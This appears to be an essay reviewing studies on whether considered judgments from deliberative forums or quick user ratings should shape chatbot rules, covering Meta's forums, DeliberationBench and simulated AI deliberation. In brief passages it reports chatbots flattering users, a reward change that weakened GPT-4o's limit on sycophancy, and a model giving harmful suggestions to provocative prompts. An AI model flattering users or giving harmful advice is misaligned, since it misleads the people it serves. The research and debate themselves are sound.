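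Bell and colleagues produced two constitutions of ten principles each. They made the first with Inverse Constitutional AI, an existing method that has a language model propose principles to explain people's choices and keeps those that best predict the choices. They made the second with their own method, drawing five principles from the reasons raters had given for their choices and five from PRISM participants' general statements about how AI should behave. For both sets of five, a language model turned people's words into principles, grouped similar ones and summarised each group.

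Of 51 people who compared the two constitutions, 41 personally preferred the one based on reasons and general statements, and 10 preferred the one inferred from choices. The result was almost the same when they picked one to govern AI for the US population. When asked why, they most often mentioned factual accuracy. Everyone who mentioned safety, ethics or fairness preferred the constitution based on reasons and statements. Half of the explanations for preferring the other constitution were about wanting direct answers.

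Another 50 people rated principles from both constitutions one at a time and scored the two sets similarly. The only significant difference was on fairness, where the principles inferred from choices did slightly better. This makes sense, because a rule about clear writing seems good by itself, and a reader has to see the whole list to notice that nothing in it forbids harmful advice. Collective Constitutional AI had people vote on one statement at a time, so its participants also had no chance to notice what was missing.

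The researchers trained a small model on each constitution, and the two models scored almost the same on standard tests. On MMLU, which tests knowledge with multiple-choice questions, they scored 62.4 and 62.1 percent. This is expected, since a few rules about tone and ethics should not improve a model's knowledge of subjects like chemistry. Their scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, were also nearly equal, which is more surprising given one constitution's emphasis on fairness. However, BBQ has the model choose from set answers, and the training may have changed how the models wrote more than which answers they chose.

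The models did differ when the researchers gave them 100 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour. The model trained on choices alone made harmful or violent suggestions in 37 percent of its replies, compared with 11 percent for the other model. The researchers classified these replies themselves, but the gap is large, and the standard tests did not detect it.

This experiment can't show that reasons make better rules than choices do, because the favoured constitution also drew on a separate set of general statements, which may account for much of its appeal. About 12 percent of those statements mentioned fairness, compared with 1 percent of the raters' reasons, and 11 percent mentioned safety, compared with 3 percent. Bell and colleagues explain that people rating a well-behaved chatbot seldom see it do anything dangerous, so they have no occasion to object. A researcher could separate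 the two influences by comparing a constitution inferred from choices with one that used only the reasons for those choices.

The raters gave reasons for their judgments, but they did so alone and nobody responded, so they were not deliberating. Bell and colleagues regard the result as a draft for the public to discuss and ratify.

### Evidence from social media

Social media companies have had longer than chatbot companies to learn what happens when a product follows people's reactions. In February 2023, Twitter ranked posts by how likely it predicted a user was to reply to, share or linger on them. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) recruited 806 users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, they collected the first ten posts this system would have shown and the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed.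 Participants saw the posts in random order and answered questions about each, including whether they wanted to see others like it.

Overall, participants liked the posts Twitter's system picked slightly more than the recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political posts less, by 0.18. The political posts it picked were much angrier, and across all topics its picks expressed more hostility toward the other political side. Earlier experiments at Twitter had found that people spent more time on the site with this system than with posts in chronological order. So for political posts, the system that kept people on the site longer showed them less of what they said they wanted.

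Milli and colleagues compared people's answers with the output of a system that had learned from the behaviour of Twitter users in general. The comparison is indirect because they did not record what their own participants clicked. Participants answered post by post, with no briefing or discussion, so their answers were not reflective judgments. The study therefore shows that two kinds of quick response can disagree before any deliberation takes place.

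The researchers also reordered each person's posts, about 20 in all, by what that person had said they wanted to see. Anger and hostility fell compared with Twitter's own selection, but nearly all of the fall in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. This may not hold for a full feed, because there were so few posts to choose from and Twitter's system had picked half of them. Still, it is a reason to doubt that asking users what they want will produce what a mixed group would agree to after talking, since users answering alone don't have to justify their choices to anyone on the other side.

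### Discussing policy with a chatbot

*DeliberationBench* examines a similar-sounding question, whether talking to a chatbot changes people's opinions in the way that deliberation does. It uses 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls, which had 2,460 participants in total. The polls were the American part of Meta's 2023 forum, the 2019 Dallas weekend, and later events on climate and on democratic reform. Half of the 12 topics concerned chatbots.

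The researchers then recruited 4,088 Americans online. Each person rated the proposals on one topic, talked to one of six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, and then rated the proposals again. Three quarters discussed the topic and the rest discussed travel, which let the researchers separate the effect of discussing the topic from the effects of using a chatbot or rating the proposals twice. A typical discussion of the topic lasted ten minutes.

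Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after these conversations as it had in the deliberative polls. This link was significant for both the chatbot proposals and those on American politics, and it didn't appear among people who had talked about travel. Individual ratings moved by 0.94 points out of ten on the political proposals and 1.30 on the chatbot ones. Both shifts are smaller than the two-point average in Luskin and colleagues' 21 polls, which covered other subjects and lasted much longer.

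In the original polls, the gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican shrank by about 0.3 points, but after the chatbot conversations it was practically unchanged. People's ratings also spread out slightly after the conversations, whereas they had drawn closer together in the polls. However, this increase in spread was not significantly different from that in the travel group.

The researchers suggest that chatbots may flatter users by agreeing with them more than a political opponent would, but did not test this. Another possibility is that a chatbot can present the other side's arguments but can't replace meeting the people who hold them. If a Republican in Dallas softened toward Democrats partly because she had spent a weekend with some, ten minutes with GPT-5 could not do the same. The experiment didn't compare a chatbot with a human partner under the same conditions,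 so we can't separate these explanations from the difference in length.

The benchmark is meant to help people judge an AI's influence without first agreeing on which opinions are correct. If someone objects that a chatbot is pushing users to the left or right, a researcher can check whether balanced discussion among citizens moved people the same way. A match doesn't show that the chatbot persuaded people fairly, since flattery and evidence can push an opinion in the same direction. A mismatch doesn't prove manipulation either, because the chatbot may have had better information than a briefing booklet from 2019. The researchers acknowledge both points and advise against training models to match the polls. The benchmark is also noisy on the chatbot questions, where few of the American shifts in Meta's forum were significant after subtracting the control group's change.

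None of this measures whether considered judgments of chatbots differ from quick reactions to them. Suppose a participant opposes hidden memory, discusses it with Claude and ends up in favour. The study records that an AI changed her opinion of a rule, but not whether she would give a thumbs-up to a recipe that relied on hidden memory, before or after the conversation. This is easy to overlook because half of the topics concerned chatbots.

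Participants rated how accurate, compelling and enjoyable the conversations were. They rated GPT-5 lower than the other models on most of these measures and rated DeepSeek's model highly. Yet all six models had about the same effect on people's opinions. So how much someone enjoys talking to a chatbot may be a poor guide to how much it is changing their mind.

### Six behaviours compared

Participants in Meta's forums considered many of the behaviours that developers disagree about, while studies of ratings have mostly examined flattery. The table below therefore has findings on both immediate and reflective judgments for only two behaviours, disclosure and offensive content, and in both cases the two kinds of judgment were about different things.

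People can want chatbots to identify themselves and still trust a reply less once it is labelled without contradicting themselves, because one purpose of a label is to help people decide how much to trust a reply. The only evidence from ratings about offensive content is that people rate replies lower when they contain refusals or disclaimers. They may do so because the chatbot refused a harmless request, and the effect was smaller in conversations about controversial subjects.

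DeliberationBench takes its chatbot proposals from Meta's 2023 forum, and none of them are about flattery. On memory, people in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* chose the answer they would rather receive, but their choices don't settle whether the chatbot may use old conversations without saying so. An empty cell marks a gap in the studies described here, which other researchers may have filled.

| Behaviour | Judgment after deliberation | Quick reaction to answers |
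|---|---|---|
| Telling users that they are talking to a chatbot | At most 5% in each of four countries wanted chatbots never to do so; 6 to 27% wanted a reminder with every reply | People trusted a reply less when they learned that it came from an AI (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Using past conversations without telling the user | American support fell from 44 to 34%, and opposition grew to 52% | |
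| Flattering the user | | People rated approving answers 9 to 15% higher than critical ones (Cheng and colleagues) |
| Romance with users | 73 to 78% in each of four countries wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship | |
| Offensive content | About half in Brazil, Spain and the United States, and 42% in Germany, would let chatbots discuss offensive topics with informed users | Replies with more refusal or disclaimer language scored about 2 points lower out of 100 (Chen and colleagues) |
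| Acting without the user's approval | Participants in India and the United States were more open to agents handling medical and financial tasks if there were privacy protections or the user approved the action first | |

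## How much weight deliberated judgments should carry in AI norms

Developers have to write rules for their chatbots without knowing whether people who had discussed an answer would rate it differently. There is an argument for putting forums ahead of clicks that does not depend on that evidence:

1. Deliberation improves the conditions under which people judge.
2. A judgment made under better conditions has more authority.
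3. So where a considered judgment conflicts with quick reactions, AI norms should follow the considered judgment.

### Better conditions for some questions

People in a good forum learn about the issue and hear objections from people unlike themselves. The news site Democracy Technologies, which observed Meta's 2023 forum, describes a group discussing whether informed users should be free to have romantic relationships with chatbots. One participant found the idea creepy, which is probably all a survey would have recorded, but then added that it could be a less harmful alternative to prostitution.

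Conditions at that forum were far from ideal, though. The two sessions lasted about three hours each, which left less than ten minutes for each of the 38 proposals, including time for questioning experts. Many participants did not realise they could end their 45-second turn early, so groups sat in silence until the time ran out. Some people kept their cameras off and contributed nothing while the observer was there. The forum still involved more thought than most people give a survey question, but a company would be unwise to treat all 38 results as mature judgments.

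The best conditions for making a judgment also depend on the question. Deliberation mainly improves judgments about general rules, especially rules with drawbacks that people can't see during a chat. It does little to improve judgments of tone unless organisers show participants real conversations, as DeepMind's researchers did.

### Why should anyone else defer?

If a forum's judgment is better informed, it is good evidence about what a company should do, but knowing best does not give anyone the right to decide. A dietician knows more about food than her neighbour and still may not choose his dinner. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), the philosopher David Estlund calls inferring authority from expertise the expert/boss fallacy.

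The argument for giving priority to deliberated judgments is stronger when the judgment is a person's own than when it comes from other people, as a forum's verdict does. If our user likes the recipe but objects after learning about the hidden memory, she has good reason to side with her later view, because it takes account of everything she knew before and more.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020) that people who did not deliberate have no reason to defer to a minipublic. Organisers choose its members to resemble the population, but the members stop resembling it once deliberation has changed their minds. An American who did not take part in Meta's forum and still favours hidden memory has heard none of the arguments that helped turn participants against it, so asking her to accept the result means asking her to defer blindly to strangers.

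Defenders of minipublics reply that we trust other people's judgment all the time. Most of us accept a jury's verdict without hearing the evidence, and forum members have no product to sell. But about a third of the American participants still favoured hidden memory at the end, and someone who didn't take part may share that minority's values rather than the majority's. Trust in a jury is easier to justify because the jury mostly decides what happened.

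Publishing the reasons along with the result helps more, because people can then weigh the arguments that changed participants' minds instead of taking the verdict on trust. Lafont herself welcomes minipublics that inform or provoke a wider public debate, but objects to using them as a substitute for it.

Her objection also has less force when a company uses a minipublic than when a government does. A minipublic that writes a law takes a decision away from voters or the people they elected, while a forum on chatbot memory takes one away from Meta's managers, whom the public did not elect either. The objection applies more strongly to Aytac's proposal, in *Big Tech, Algorithmic Power, and Democratic Control*, to give boards of randomly selected citizens authority over the platforms' algorithms. Aytac wants to curb the companies' power without giving too much of it to governments, but almost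 everyone subject to a board's decisions would have taken no part in its discussions.

### Protecting users from their own choices

A widower might spend his evenings talking to a chatbot that plays a romantic partner, knowing that it is a machine and giving it a thumbs-up every night. About three quarters of participants in each of the four countries in Meta's study wanted chatbots limited to friendly companionship. A company that adopted this limit would override an adult's informed choice, either for his own good or because other people dislike it.

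This charge of paternalism does not apply to every rule a forum might support. A rule requiring chatbots to tell users when they draw on old conversations gives our user a new choice. A rule against storing what she says about her father's diabetes would protect him. Participants in the 2024 forum had a similar concern for people outside the conversation. CDDRL reports that they found it more acceptable for agents to help with a user's relationships if the other person knew.

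When a rule restricts only an informed adult, a majority vote by other people is a weak justification. Evidence of harm would be a better one, as would evidence that the widower himself wants a limit, just as the party guest hoped someone would take the chips away. A company could ask him between conversations whether he wants a limit and let him set it. It could also adopt the forum's choice as the default and let adults change it. Children need firmer protection because their consent to a romantic conversation with a chatbot doesn't count for much.

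### Who writes the agenda

Giving forums more authority also gives more power to whoever chooses their questions. *Big Tech-driven deliberative projects* (Malkin and Alnemr, 2024) examines the purpose, design and outcomes of deliberations that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic commissioned. Malkin told Democracy Technologies that even governments are rarely willing to accept whatever citizens propose. By her account, the sponsor limits what a deliberation can achieve before anyone selects participants or experts.

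Meta's generative AI and governance teams worked with Stanford to set the topics of the 2023 forum, and Meta chose the countries. Meta says it looks for topics that are significant, involve difficult trade-offs and reach beyond a single product. These criteria are sensible, but they leave Meta to decide which difficult questions the public gets to answer. Chang and colleagues report the 38 proposals under 12 headings, none of which mentions children, and all the participants were adults.

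A balanced briefing cannot make up for a question missing from the agenda. If participants raise a new concern in discussion, the final questionnaire has no question about it, so the results don't show how many participants share it. The Polis exercise handled this better because participants could add their own statements.

*Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's forums and Collective Constitutional AI as initial steps toward democratic governance of AI. An obvious next step would be to let an independent body write part of the agenda. A company could also promise, before seeing the results, to adopt any proposal that reaches a stated level of support or explain publicly why it won't.

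### What Meta says its forums changed

Meta made no such promise in 2023. Democracy Technologies found that some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them and what it would do with their answers. Governments that hold deliberations often promise only to consider the recommendations, but voters can punish a government for ignoring those recommendations.

The results came out in April 2024. In *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI*, Broxmeyer wrote for Meta that they "can help plan for future work" and that deliberation had increased support for using past conversations, as long as people are informed. Support rose by about four percentage points on average across all participants, but Chang and colleagues' figures show that it rose only in Spain and the United States and fell slightly in Brazil and Germany.

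By March 2026 Meta also credited the forum with guiding features such as notifications that tell users about AI activity, and with helping a team of designers and product experts choose a more neutral default for AI agents. That default fits the forum's results well. Of the proposals on offensive topics, the most popular in all four countries was to make chatbots predictable and inoffensive by default, which 73 percent of Brazilian participants supported.

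The most specific change came from the 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, Meta's term for its virtual worlds. Meta says this forum directly influenced its decision to offer creators "mute assist", a tool that automatically detects speech in public worlds.

These accounts are plausible but hard to check, because Meta mostly says that a forum "informed" or "guided" a decision without saying what it had planned beforehand. A company might have added notifications anyway because users or regulators expected them. After the 2024 forum, the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab announced that Meta would disclose more about how it uses the results, and that the lab would hold calls to tell past participants about Meta's response. Meta's account of the industry-wide forum on agents lists findings but no product changes, though Meta last updated it only four months after the event.

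### Romance in the forum and in the rulebook

Meta's account of the 2023 forum does not mention the majority in favour of friendly companionship. In August 2025 Reuters reported that Meta's internal rules permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, which carries the Reuters report, the rules ran to more than 200 pages and defined acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's chatbots. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved them.

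Meta confirmed the document was genuine. A spokesman said the examples were mistakes and contradicted company policy, and Meta removed them after Reuters asked about them. Meta declined to provide the updated rules, so outsiders cannot compare them with the forum's verdicts.

Nothing in the forum's published results suggests that the majority who favored friendly companionship would have made an exception for children. Yet nearly two years later, Meta's written rules allowed romantic conversations with children. This doesn't prove that anyone at Meta considered the forum's verdict and rejected it. Meta had not promised to adopt the verdict, and according to the document, its standards were not necessarily "ideal or even preferable". But a large majority in every country was evidently not enough to keep Meta from allowing these conversations.

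Pressure for engagement may be part of the reason. Common Dreams relays Reuters' reporting that current and former employees thought the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on boosting engagement. Two of them said Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment. The sources are unnamed, so their accounts are hard to assess. If they are right, Meta gave more weight to reactive signals than to the considered judgments it had paid to collect.

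A letter from Senator Markey's office criticises Meta for leaving the rules in place until Reuters exposed them. A forum disbands after its weekend, so it cannot notice if a company does the opposite of what its members wanted. Someone else has to check, and they need access to the company's rules to do it.

### Limits from forums, choices from ratings

Many conflicts between forums and clicks disappear if a company uses each to answer the questions it suits. Considered judgments can set limits on what a chatbot may do, and reactive signals can choose among the versions that stay within those limits. In mathematical form:

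**Choose the version v that maximises R(v), subject to Bₖ(v) ≤ Lₖ for every rule k**

R(v) is the average rating that users give version v. Bₖ(v) is how often it breaks rule k, and Lₖ is the highest rate the developer will tolerate. This limit may have to be slightly above zero, because no developer can guarantee that a chatbot will never make a mistake.

Suppose a forum has backed two rules: a chatbot must tell users whenever it draws on old conversations, and users must be able to delete their history. The developer tolerates a missing notice in at most 0.1 percent of answers and allows no exceptions on deletion. The numbers in this example are invented.

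| Version | Average rating out of 5 | Answers that use memory without notice | Users can delete history | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent memory | 4.5 | 12% | Yes | No |
| Memory with notice, permanent history | 4.4 | 0.05% | No | No |
| Memory with notice | 4.3 | 0.05% | Yes | Yes |
| No memory | 3.9 | 0% | Nothing to delete | Yes |

Users rate silent memory highest, but it breaks the rule on notice. The version with a permanent history breaks the rule on deletion. Of the two that remain, users prefer memory with notice, so the developer releases that one. The developer didn't need the forum to judge whether memory makes recipes better, or user ratings to determine whether secrecy is acceptable.

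A developer might instead subtract a penalty for breaking the rule. Suppose the score is the rating minus *w* times the share of answers without notice. If *w* is 1, silent memory scores 4.5 − 0.12 = 4.38 and memory with notice scores just under 4.3, so silent memory wins. The developer would have to set *w* above about 1.7 to reverse this, or above about 4.2 if users' rating of silent memory rose to 4.8. Under a fixed limit, higher ratings can never justify breaking the rule. OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o suggests why this matters, since the company believes the reward signals it added weakened the one that had been limiting flattery.

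The example also gives a rough measure of what users lose under the rules, since they rate the permitted version 0.2 points lower than silent memory. The company could report this gap to the next forum, whose members might decide that it is too large to accept. The company should also warn them that some of the gap may exist only because users of the silent version didn't know what it was doing.

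### Where this arrangement fails

Ratings still determine chatbot behavior on everything that Meta's 2023 forum did not discuss. None of the forum's proposals was about flattery, so a company could follow all the results and still train a sycophantic chatbot. Developers also need limits from other sources, including accuracy tests and expert judgment.

A developer can satisfy a vague rule without serving its purpose. "If the user is informed" could mean a clear sentence beside the recipe or a line in the terms of service. A developer who selects for high ratings will tend to end up with the least noticeable disclosure that still passes the test. Organisers could reduce this problem by showing participants sample screens and asking which count as informing the user.

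Some judgments are too evenly split to justify a limit. Spanish and American participants divided almost evenly on offensive topics, so neither a ban nor a general permission would represent them well. Almost nobody said a chatbot should "never" identify itself, which supports a minimum requirement, but how often it does so can be left to users' settings or ratings.

Rules can also conflict. After deliberating, 65 percent of Brazilian participants wanted chatbots to use information such as a user's online activity to personalise their replies, but 61 percent wanted chatbots to prioritise standard replies that don't rely on it. At least 26 percent must have supported both. If a developer turned both answers into strict limits, those limits might rule out every version of the chatbot.

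Countries that disagree about a proposal can sometimes agree on a modified version. Only 32 percent of German participants favoured using online activity, about half the Brazilian share. When the proposal required the user's permission, majorities in both countries supported it, with 58 percent in favour in Germany and 83 percent in Brazil. Without such a compromise, a company has to write separate rules for each country or apply the strictest one everywhere, which lets one country's majority decide for the rest.

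Verdicts also become outdated. Most of the large shifts in Dallas had faded within a year, and products change even faster. Showing a notice beside a recipe is simple, but an agent that books a holiday might draw on old conversations at dozens of steps. A company could give each rule an expiry date, and hold another forum sooner if the product changes enough to raise questions earlier participants never considered.

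### Faster and cheaper forums

Frequent forums would be expensive and might still be too slow. Meta published the results of its October 2023 forum about six months later, and by the following October the organisers had turned to AI agents. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* argues that only a global consultation run mainly online would be fast enough, and that only the big AI platforms can reach enough people. ChatGPT alone has more than a billion monthly users. But AI companies that hosted the consultation on their own chatbots would control the channel and have a stake in the answer.

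The Stanford platform already cuts costs by using software instead of human moderators. People still do the talking and judging, and the faults Democracy Technologies saw, such as the silent 45-second turns, should be fairly easy to fix.

Tessler and colleagues (2024) gave AI a larger role. Their system, the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, drafts a statement that members of a group might all accept. The members rate it, and the system revises it in response. Participants preferred its statements to ones that human mediators had written. This could save a lot of time, because one system can serve many groups at once.

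Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, does not dispute this result but doubts that it shows successful deliberation. People might like a statement because they have worked through their differences, or because the system has found a wording vague enough to offend nobody. Their ratings look the same in both cases. Developers face the same problem with thumbs-up ratings, and a mediator built to win approval could flatter a whole group. A fairer test would compare how people's views changed with the AI mediator, with a human one and with no discussion. *DeliberationBench* gives some reason for caution, since talking to a chatbot, unlike deliberative polls, did not bring the parties closer together.

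*Can LLMs advance democratic values?* (2024) points out that Big Tech companies funded many of the projects that use language models to support democratic decisions. This funding is a reason to want independent tests before a company relies on such a system to write its own rules, though it doesn't make the findings wrong.

Simulating the participants would be even cheaper. A company could have five chatbots discuss a proposal overnight and treat their conclusion as the public's. Flechtner tested this idea in 1,980 runs on 12 topics that real citizens' assemblies had discussed, using models such as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5. In each run, five AI agents answered a questionnaire twice. In two thirds of the runs, they talked for two rounds between the questionnaires, and in the rest they didn't talk.

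To measure the effect, Flechtner used the Deliberative Reason Index, which political scientists developed for human assemblies. Participants rate a list of considerations, such as values and arguments, and rank some policies. For each pair of people, the researcher calculates how closely their ratings of the considerations correlate, and does the same for their policy rankings. The index depends on the gap between the two correlations:

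**Index = 1 − 2 × average gap across all pairs**

If Ana's and Ben's views have a correlation of 0.6 on considerations and 0.5 on policies, their gap is 0.1. If the average gap in the group is 0.3, the index is 0.4. A group can score well even if its members disagree, because the index is high when people agree about as much on policies as they do on considerations.

| | Human participants | AI agents |
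|---|---|---|
| Quality of the discussion, from 0 to 4 | 2.98 | 2.94 |
| Change in the index | +0.099 | +0.029 |
| Spread of views before discussion | 18.8 | 6.5 |
| Change in the spread | −1.2 | +0.3 |

The index and spread figures for AI come from agents whose instructions stated the norms of good deliberation. The agents were as polite as people and gave reasons about as well, but their initial views were about a third as varied, and discussion did much less to connect their policy choices with their reasons. That connection strengthened most on a practical question about a bridge and weakened on some contested questions, such as a policy on begging in the Swedish city of Uppsala.

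The set-up explains part of the lack of variety. Most groups consisted of five copies of one model with the same instructions, and Flechtner used a setting that removes most of the randomness from a model's answers. Mixing models from different companies raised the starting spread only to about 9.5. In a pilot of 60 runs, giving the agents value profiles drawn from real participants' answers raised the spread to 27.7, more than among people, but the index did not improve. The pilot was small, and Flechtner relies largely on his own earlier study. Newer models might do better, though the more recent ones had no consistent advantage in a separate comparison of 54 models with human participants.

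Flechtner concludes that language models can support human deliberation but should not replace the people in it. A company could reasonably use simulated groups to find confusing proposals or missing arguments before a forum meets. Treating the simulated groups' conclusions as considered judgments would be inaccurate and circular, because developers train many of these models on people's quick choices between answers, and the forum's rules are supposed to limit the influence of such choices.
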